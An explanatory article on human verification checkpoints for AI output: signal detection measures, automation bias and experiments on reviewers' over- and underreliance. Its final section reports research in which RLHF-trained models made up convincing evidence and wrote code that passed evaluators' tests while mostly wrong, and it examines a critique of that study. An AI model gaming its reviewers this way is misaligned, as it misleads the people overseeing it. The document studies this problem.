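# Human review of AI-generated work: keeping reviewers critical of persuasive output

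## What is a verification checkpoint, and what counts as success?

A verification checkpoint is a point at which a person must judge AI-generated work before anyone uses, publishes, merges or acts on it. Editors, senior doctors and code reviewers were checking their colleagues' work in this way long before AI. AI systems now produce reports, code, analyses and research drafts faster than anyone can read them, and the organisations that use them often rely on a human reviewer to catch the mistakes. Many people also check AI output for themselves. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they did it at least some of the time, for example by comparing the output with other online sources.

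A checkpoint can fail even with a reviewer in place. The reviewer may approve wrong work or reject correct work, and a checkpoint that is good at avoiding one of these errors may be bad at avoiding the other.

### The parts of a checkpoint

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates real-time oversight with a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on one patient. The work is the draft report, and the reviewer is the radiologist. The evidence is the scan and whatever the hospital's systems show about the patient, and the time is whatever the department allots. The possible verdicts are to sign the report, correct it, or discard it and write a new one. The radiologist also has the power to stop the work, because the report must not reach the treating doctor until the radiologist signs it.

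Gaube and colleagues split oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, the reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs the authority and skill to act, and some action has to be feasible at that moment. Each of these conditions can fail separately. For example, a radiologist who can read the AI's text but cannot open the scan can judge only whether the text is plausible.

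A checkpoint that has the power to stop an action on paper can easily lose it in practice. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building a queue to hold the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) until a person approved them. An audit found ways around the queue. Some scripts kept running when a component was missing, so an action could go ahead without approval. Jarmak writes that a gate that cannot change what gets executed only records approval.

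Jarmak audits such gates against four conditions from Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, have access to the evidence before the action takes effect, be free to exercise judgement (which an unmanageable queue or a forced default prevents), and intend to do the job. Jarmak points out that the framework comes without empirical validation, so it is a checklist for finding broken gates, and a gate that passes may still catch little.

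The EU's AI Act has some of the same requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and halt it. The article does not generally require a signature on every output. The closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. These duties will not apply until December 2027 for areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

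### Where checkpoints sit

Some checkpoints occur while an AI system is being trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. Raters compare or score the model's answers. Developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. A rater who chooses between two answers to a medical question is working at a checkpoint, and if the chosen answer is wrong, training pushes the model towards more answers like it.

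Signing off a report is the most familiar kind of verification checkpoint. An analyst receives an AI-drafted brief with figures from three companies' filings, checks the figures against the filings, and signs the brief.

In software, the checkpoint is usually the merge, when a proposed change joins the shared code. The reviewer can see exactly which lines changed, run the tests, and delay the merge for as long as the review takes. Jarmak considers this unusually good access to evidence compared with what reviewers have in other settings, such as decisions on government benefits.

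Approving an agent's action is harder to place, because the effect may be immediate. Jarmak's own rules let an agent restart a service without asking, since another restart can often undo the damage, but require fresh confirmation each time it tries to delete a branch of the code. The confirmation has to come before the deletion, because a reviewer can only document an irreversible step after it happens.

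### Verdict against truth

Besides accepting or rejecting work, reviewers edit it, ask for evidence, or pass the case to someone else. In the counts below, an edit that fixes an error counts as rejecting wrong work, and an edit that spoils a correct passage counts as rejecting correct work. Each output is then either right or wrong, and either accepted or rejected. The counts come from an invented case in which an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong.

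| | Output is wrong (100) | Output is right (900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer rejects or corrects it | Caught error: 40 | False alarm: 45 |
| Reviewer approves it | Escaped error: 60 | Correct approval: 855 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The other 60 wrong outputs pass the checkpoint and are called escaped errors.

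People who receive the approved work get 915 outputs, of which 60, or about 6.6%, are wrong. Without review, 10% would have been wrong, so the checkpoint helped, but most of the errors still got through. Of the 85 rejected outputs, 45 were fine, because even a 5% false alarm rate produces many mistaken rejections when there are nine times as many correct outputs as wrong ones.

These measures belong to signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to human oversight. Its main use here is to separate a reviewer's skill from the reviewer's strictness. Write H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, and let z turn a rate into the matching position on the standard bell curve. Then:

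- sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong work from right work, is d′ = z(H) − z(F);
- the criterion, or how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before rejecting, is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

For the invented reviewer, d′ is about 1.39 and c about 0.95. A positive c means reluctance to reject. Suppose the same person, no more skilled, becomes stricter and catches 60 of the 100 errors. On the theory's usual assumptions, the false alarm rate then rises to nearly 13%, and the reviewer sends back about 115 good outputs. Catching 20 more errors therefore adds about 70 false alarms. If reviewing time is the same either way, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if an escaped error does more than three and a half times the harm of a false alarm. An error in a drug dose would easily meet that condition, but an error in the wording of an internal memo probably wouldn't.

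Studies define hits and false alarms differently, so comparing their rates requires checking each paper's definitions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts rejecting an error as a "hit" and rejecting a correct answer as a "false alarm", as above. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate as the chance of accepting correct advice and the false alarm rate as the chance of accepting incorrect advice. A high false alarm rate therefore indicates a suspicious reviewer in the first paper and a gullible one in the second.

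### Why overall accuracy misleads

The hypothetical reviewer gets 895 of 1,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 89.5%. Someone who approves everything without opening it scores 90%. The stricter reviewer, who catches 50% more errors, scores about 84.5%.

This happens whenever errors are rare, because right outputs make up most of the total. It also means that the catch rate can fall without changing the accuracy figure. If the reviewer grows lax, catching only 20 errors and sending back only 25 good outputs, the verdict is still right 895 times, but escaped errors rise from 60 to 80. A better AI system can also hide a decline in reviewing. If wrong outputs halve to 50 and the catch rate halves to 20%, while the false alarm rate stays the same, accuracy rises to about 91%.

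Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before declaring a theme present, which shifted their mistakes towards seeing themes that were not there. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this effect. A group that got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. The participants were laypeople doing 20 short puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a radiology department.

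Researchers often measure the accuracy of people's final decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, chosen because each measured appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice, and only 8 reported how often they rejected correct advice.

All of these measures require knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters know this in advance, but an organisation reviewing real work has to estimate its catch rate, for instance by planting known errors.

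### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Each time this happens at a checkpoint, an error escapes, so a 40% catch rate means a 60% rate of overreliance on wrong outputs.

Underreliance means rejecting or discounting AI output that is correct. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results. Underreliance corresponds to the false alarm cell of the table. Organisations can easily overlook it because good work that a reviewer discards never reaches anyone who might complain.

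Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. It is one of several causes of overreliance. A reviewer may also approve a wrong output because they lack the time to check it or the knowledge to see the fault. Article 14 of the AI Act does not distinguish the bias from the overreliance it causes, since it uses "automation bias" for the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

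Researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a reviewer who accepts an AI's wrong answer is overrelying on it, even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. A newer approach, which about half of their 22 studies use, records the person's own answer first and scores only the cases where it differs from the AI's. This isolates the AI's influence, which is what psychologists want to measure. The traditional count is more useful for someone running a checkpoint, because a wrong figure in a published report does the same harm even if the reviewer would have made the mistake without the AI.

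### Checking the answer or redoing the work

A checkpoint saves effort only if judging the work is easier than doing it. Sometimes it is far easier. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds everyday examples, such as running the code, putting the sum through a calculator, or clicking the link to see whether the page exists. In each case the reviewer can check the AI's answer against something outside it, without retracing how the AI got there.

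Where no such test exists, checking the work becomes closer to redoing it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a scale of increasing effort, from spotting obvious errors to independent recomputation or asking a specialist. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. The paper bases this claim on experience, not timings, and the claim is weaker where a good set of tests exists. In Wei's more extreme example, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

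For office work there are some timings. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI built on professional tasks, put the average time for an expert to do a task at 404 minutes and to review an AI system's attempt at 109. Suppose the expert reviews every attempt and does the whole task by hand whenever the attempt falls short. If a share w of attempts is good enough, the expected time is

model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes.

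The model's own time is a few minutes at most, so reviewing its work is faster than working unaided once w exceeds roughly 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o, an older model, produced work that beat the human expert's only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have been slower than working unaided. GPT-5, at 39%, made the expert 1.12 times faster. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even a perfect model could make the expert at most 3.6 times faster if every output still gets 109 minutes of review.

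The formula assumes the expert's verdict is correct and adds no penalty for wrong attempts that pass review, even though, according to the benchmark's own account, catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive. Lijo proposes considering both the time the AI saves and the extra defects that a blind audit finds in the finished work, compared with work done without AI. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but results in three more defective outputs per hundred, it saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes, on average, to fix later.

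In Lijo's illustration, two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take ninety minutes to write without AI. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it, and finishes in six minutes.

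## Why do reviewers accept wrong AI output?

Many errors escape because checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. The analyst who approved the AI-drafted brief after six minutes saved twenty-eight minutes compared with the colleague who checked it against the filings, and if the draft had been right, the extra checking would have changed nothing. But effort isn't the whole explanation. In one experiment, teachers left wrong grades partly uncorrected even though they could easily work out the right grade from the page. In another, radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave a good AI system too little weight.

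### Checking costs effort

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people gave reasons for not checking AI output. Some used AI only for things that didn't matter much. Some trusted it, including people who had checked at first but stopped as they got used to it. Others said they used AI to be quick, and checking was "an extra step" that would defeat the purpose. About 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This takes little effort but finds only the errors that are visible on the surface. Because people were describing their own habits, we can't tell from the survey how many errors their checking finds.

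The reasons people gave fit a simple rule of checking when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and always finds the error, and an error that escapes takes the organisation 200 minutes to repair. Checking then saves the organisation time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. But if only 50 of those minutes fall on the reviewer, checking saves the reviewer time only when the chance is above 20%. A rational reviewer can therefore check much less than the organisation would like.

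Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models this trade-off for a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good enough. The recruiter uses a signal from the AI system to work out the probability that the candidate is good, then either acts on that probability or finds out the truth at a cost, C, expressed as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth. The recruiter checks only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks only when the AI's signal leaves at least a 10% chance of a mistake.

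A more precise AI gives more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. The AI also makes fewer errors, but that may not make up for the reduced checking. The figures below use the model's formulas and assume that half the candidates are good and C is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of candidates checked | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
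| 75% | 80% | 96% | 10 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 88% | 16 |
| 97% | 10% | 79% | 7 |

The second AI makes half as many errors as the first, yet more errors get past the recruiters. The third makes so few that fewer get past them than with the second, even though recruiters catch the smallest share. Dell'Acqua assumes in the model that a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the right answer. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but argues that the tension between better AI and less human effort would remain without this assumption.

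### Attention falls as errors become rarer

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. One group worked without AI. The others got AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which kind they had. Before the main task, they practised with the AI on eight applications and got feedback. Recruiters could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

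Recruiters with the 85% system made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% system. Those using the weaker AI spent longer on each application, tried harder to find information about the candidates, and were less likely to follow the recommendation automatically. They also got better at working with the AI over time. These effects came mostly from the more experienced recruiters.

Inattention can't fully explain why recruiters with the better AI did worse. A recruiter who followed the 85% system blindly would have been right about 85% of the time. So either the other group beat that score with a weaker tool, or some recruiters with the better tool overrode correct recommendations. The popular version of the result also goes further than Dell'Acqua's abstract, which compares recruiters with high-quality AI only to those with low-quality AI. In *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins (2024),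 *Human-AI collaboration*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This may be partly because people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible has reason to do the same when errors are rare, because most vague suspicions then turn out to be false.

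Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the invented reviewer, whose sensitivity is 1.39, treats an escaped error and a false alarm as equally bad. The strategy that gives the most correct verdicts then catches about 76% of errors when half the outputs are wrong, 19% when one in ten is wrong, and under 2% when one in fifty is wrong. The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in all three cases. The catch rate falls because the reviewer is maximizing correct verdicts, which is the wrong goal at most real checkpoints, where an escaped error does more harm than a false alarm.

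### Readable drafts get lighter editing

Reviewers who check only what looks suspicious will miss errors that look plausible. Language models can write fluently even when they are wrong, and training them to win human approval may make this worse. Text that is easy to read also tends to seem more credible, which gives reviewers another reason not to check it.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how much people change AI-written text. The 297 participants in their analysis had a background in computer science, and each prepared three abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some received the original abstracts of published papers, and others received versions that GPT-4o wrote from the same papers' content. Participants earned an extra $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random.

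When participants in Hazra and colleagues' study didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed about 310 characters in the average human-written abstract and about 63 fewer in the AI versions. They rated the AI abstracts as slightly more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68, and generally edited less when they found an abstract readable, whoever had written it. Their trust in AI and their experience with it made little difference. This suggests that the text itself mattered more than people's opinion of the technology, although the evidence on readability isn't entirely consistent. Among the AI abstracts alone, readability no longer predicted the amount of editing once the analysis accounted for participants' confidence and other traits.

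People with doctorates, by contrast, edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones, perhaps because they were better at spotting the oddities of AI writing. When participants knew the source, the gap in editing between AI and human abstracts shrank to about 37 characters and was no longer statistically significant. This was mainly because participants became more reluctant to change text they knew a human had written.

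The trial doesn't show that light editing let errors through. Hazra and colleagues planted no mistakes, and when the source was hidden, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, which is no real difference. Participants may have changed the AI abstracts less because there was less to fix. The worry for a checkpoint is that reviewers will miss a wrong number in a readable draft, and testing that requires a different experiment.

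### Anchors and labels: the Greek teachers

A draft or suggested answer can also act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A randomly assigned label attributed this grade to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers also saw which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade. They then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

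Teachers were more willing to let an unfairly low grade stand if they thought it came from an AI. In the harsh condition, four of the five answers were correct and the work deserved 8, but the suggested grade was 5. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested it ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers and their regions, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label.

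In the lenient condition, only one answer was correct and the work deserved a grade of 2. The label made no statistically significant difference to the average distance from the fair grade, which was about 1.8 points with the AI label and 1.9 with the human label. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with the AI label reducing the distance by up to 0.6 points or increasing it by up to 0.4.

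The suggested grade seems to have influenced teachers more than the label saying who had suggested it. The planted error was three points, and even teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague left a gap of one to two points. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so some of this gap may reflect how they would have graded anyway, for example by giving credit for effort. But Goulas and colleagues report that teachers stuck closely to the suggested grade in both conditions.

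Goulas and colleagues suggest that the AI label matters only for harsh grades because harshness looks like a sign of competence, so teachers defer to a strict AI and are suspicious of a generous one. In their statistical analysis, how able teachers thought the grader was accounts for most of the effect in the harsh condition. This explanation is shaky. Teachers answered the questions about ability after they had chosen a grade, so the grade may have influenced their answers. They also rated the supposed human grader as more able than the AI in both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent.

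The label effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers, and those who considered themselves good with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but there's no sign that being comfortable with technology makes someone better at reviewing its output. The stakes were low, as each teacher graded one exercise from an invented student in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers might check more carefully if they had to explain the grade to a parent.

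### Taking over an answer without working it out

The teachers had the marked answers in front of them, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only its reply. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest.

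The experiments use seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs €0.10, but the right answer is €0.05.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it on only about half the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

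| Condition | Share of problems answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of the people who followed its wrong answer would have made the same mistake unaided. Most people are drawn to that answer anyway, and people working alone got more than half the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% with access to it is a better measure of the harm. This fall of about 14 percentage points is across all problems, including those where people never opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where people consulted it.

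People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those working alone. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. At a checkpoint, a reviewer's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether they had caught the errors.

Shaw and Nave then tried to change this pattern. In a second experiment with 485 people, they gave some only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit made everyone less accurate, but people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72%) and without it (75%). In a third experiment, payment for correct answers and feedback after each problem improved performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy.

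It is harder to establish whether people stopped thinking, because the experiments recorded their answers and not their thoughts. Someone could consider the chatbot's explanation carefully and still find it convincing. Relying on the chatbot wasn't foolish either, since participants couldn't have known that it would be wrong about half the time. Their overall accuracy was still about 51%, slightly better than that of people working alone. Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better than the person. It becomes a problem at a checkpoint because the organisation is paying for a second judgement, and a reviewer who surrenders only repeats the AI's.

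### When people give AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists made a different kind of mistake. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of the probability that each condition was present. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the readings with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

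Giving them the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. They did pay attention to the estimates, and their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but a good deal less than they should have. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined the two sources with an equation based on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a condition is present:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds.

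An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1, as long as the AI term included only what the AI's evidence added to the radiologist's own. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI then supplies independent evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. The probability should rise to 69%, but with the estimated weights it rises to only 34%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in their model, a radiologist whose only mistake is giving good evidence too little weight still benefits from it. That mistake alone therefore can't explain why AI made some readings worse. Their explanation is that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both came largely from the same X-ray, and so counted some of the same evidence twice.

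This double counting was most harmful when the AI's prediction was uncertain. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, while an ideal reasoner with the same information would have lowered them. AI also made readings worse when the radiologist was confident without it that a condition was absent. It helped when the radiologist was unsure or when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and 48% of the radiologists did better on average with AI than without it.

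Hostility to AI doesn't explain why the radiologists gave its output little weight. They had studied the system's performance and seen fifty examples of its output, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey at the end. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference either.

### What decides which way people err

No single experiment compares all these situations, and they differ in much more than the AI. But one difference is that the radiologists had their own trained opinion about every image, while the puzzle solvers could open the chatbot before trying the problem.

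People seem harder to persuade once they have their own answer, even when the advice is correct. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people first judged faces themselves and then, on some trials, saw advice from an AI. They felt confident when they rejected wrong advice, but when correct advice led them to abandon a wrong answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. Forming an opinion first may therefore protect against overreliance on AI but make underreliance more likely.

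People's expectations of the AI also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93% of those told about possible errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not told. People who accepted more of the AI's wrong advice also tended to find it more helpful, so user satisfaction may be a poor measure of whether a checkpoint is working. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

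Whether independent judgment helps a reviewer depends on how good the AI is. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves. This helped them with the system that was right 75% of the time, because there were plenty of errors to correct. It made them less accurate with the system that was always right, because every departure from its advice was a mistake.

Telling reviewers in general to trust AI more, or less, would therefore have mixed results. If the radiologists had given more weight to all of the AI's output, they would have done better on the cases where it was confident and correct. But they would have moved further in the wrong direction on many of the uncertain cases, where they were already counting the same evidence twice.

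## Do AI systems learn to convince reviewers rather than to be right?

Reviewers sometimes miss errors that are hard to see, and the way developers train a model can make its errors harder to see. Training on people's approval rewards a model for mistakes that people don't notice, even if no developer wants that. The best-known experiment on this has a serious flaw, and the clearest cases from deployed products involve flattery more than false answers.

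### How approval can reward a hidden error

Suppose a model is being trained to answer questions about long contracts. Raters with a few minutes per answer approve most of the right answers, but also some wrong ones, usually those with mistakes that are hard to spot. RLHF trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' approval, so the reward model also learns to give high scores to the kinds of mistakes they miss. Training makes obvious errors rarer because they score badly, but it doesn't remove the errors that raters missed, because those score as well as correct answers.

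*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and how the reward model scores it. Training raises the reward model's score, although developers care about correctness.

The size of the problem depends on how well the raters can tell right from wrong. If H is their catch rate and F their false alarm rate, they approve a correct output with probability 1 − F and a wrong one with probability 1 − H. The average reward for being right instead of wrong is therefore

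(1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F.

H − F is 0.35 for the hypothetical reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good work. It is zero for raters who can't tell good work from bad, so their approval doesn't reward the model for being right.

A model can also win more approval without making fewer mistakes. Here is the same reviewer with 1,000 outputs:

| | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Outputs approved | Escaped errors |
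| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 40% | 915 | 60 |
| The model makes half as many errors | 50 | 40% | about 933 | 30 |
| The errors become harder to spot | 100 | 20% | 935 | 80 |

A developer who looked only at approval would slightly prefer the last model, which lets through more than twice as many errors as the second. Which of the two a training run produces depends partly on whether being right or sounding right is easier to learn. Giving correct answers is a good way to win approval if the model can work them out, but if the questions are too hard for it, sounding right may be the only way.

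A falling catch rate doesn't prove that a model has learned to mislead. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 errors and training removes exactly those 40, the catch rate falls to zero, even though the model has improved and reviewers miss the same 60 errors as before. A fair test has to compare errors on the same questions.

### A reading task and a programming task

Wen and colleagues ran such a test on two small models that are now far behind the best. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

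For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of arguments in the same kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they didn't have enough human judgements, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

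Wen and colleagues first dropped candidates who were careless or agreed blindly in practice rounds. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

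| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect the removal of easy errors. After RLHF, evaluators in that reading setting did worse than chance.

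Less effort doesn't explain the decline. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so the decline wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues looked through examples to see what RLHF had changed. In the reading task, the model had made up evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. It made subtler errors about cause and effect,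 and was less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other within an argument.

In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to find fault with. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators struggled to follow them and relied on their own tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

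When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward in the reading task was flawed in a way that ordinary RLHF is not. When they reran the experiment, about 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, whatever the question. The letter was A in some runs and B in others.

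They found in the code that during training the model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and in 86 to 88% of cases it judged that too little remained to settle the question. The reward model never received the story. It scored the argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so the score could reflect little beyond plausibility. In the terms used above, H − F was probably close to zero. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward depended little on whether it did.

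Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story. This required a newer model that could take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning step was enough to stop the decline.

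The rerun covered only the reading task with the general reward, and it included no human evaluators. It did not repeat the setting behind the 24.1-point figure, which used a task-specific reward model that also wasn't given the story. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. They didn't retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on code.

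Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people short of time can't check every answer against a long article and judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the choice. The second objection is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the story isn't among them. But the main text presents the setup as a standard pipeline, and few readers would have guessed from the table that the story was missing.

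The reply is only partly convincing. Some reviewers do have to judge a text without the evidence behind it, such as a radiologist who can read the AI's report but can't open the scan. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to use it, so the reward model was given less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

Nobody has challenged the finding that these human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, so it still stands. Training against a judge that can't check the facts can therefore produce errors that fool people who can check some of them. The reading results don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the 24.1-point figure is not an estimate for commercial models. The programming result is better evidence because two simple tests reasonably resemble a hurried code review.

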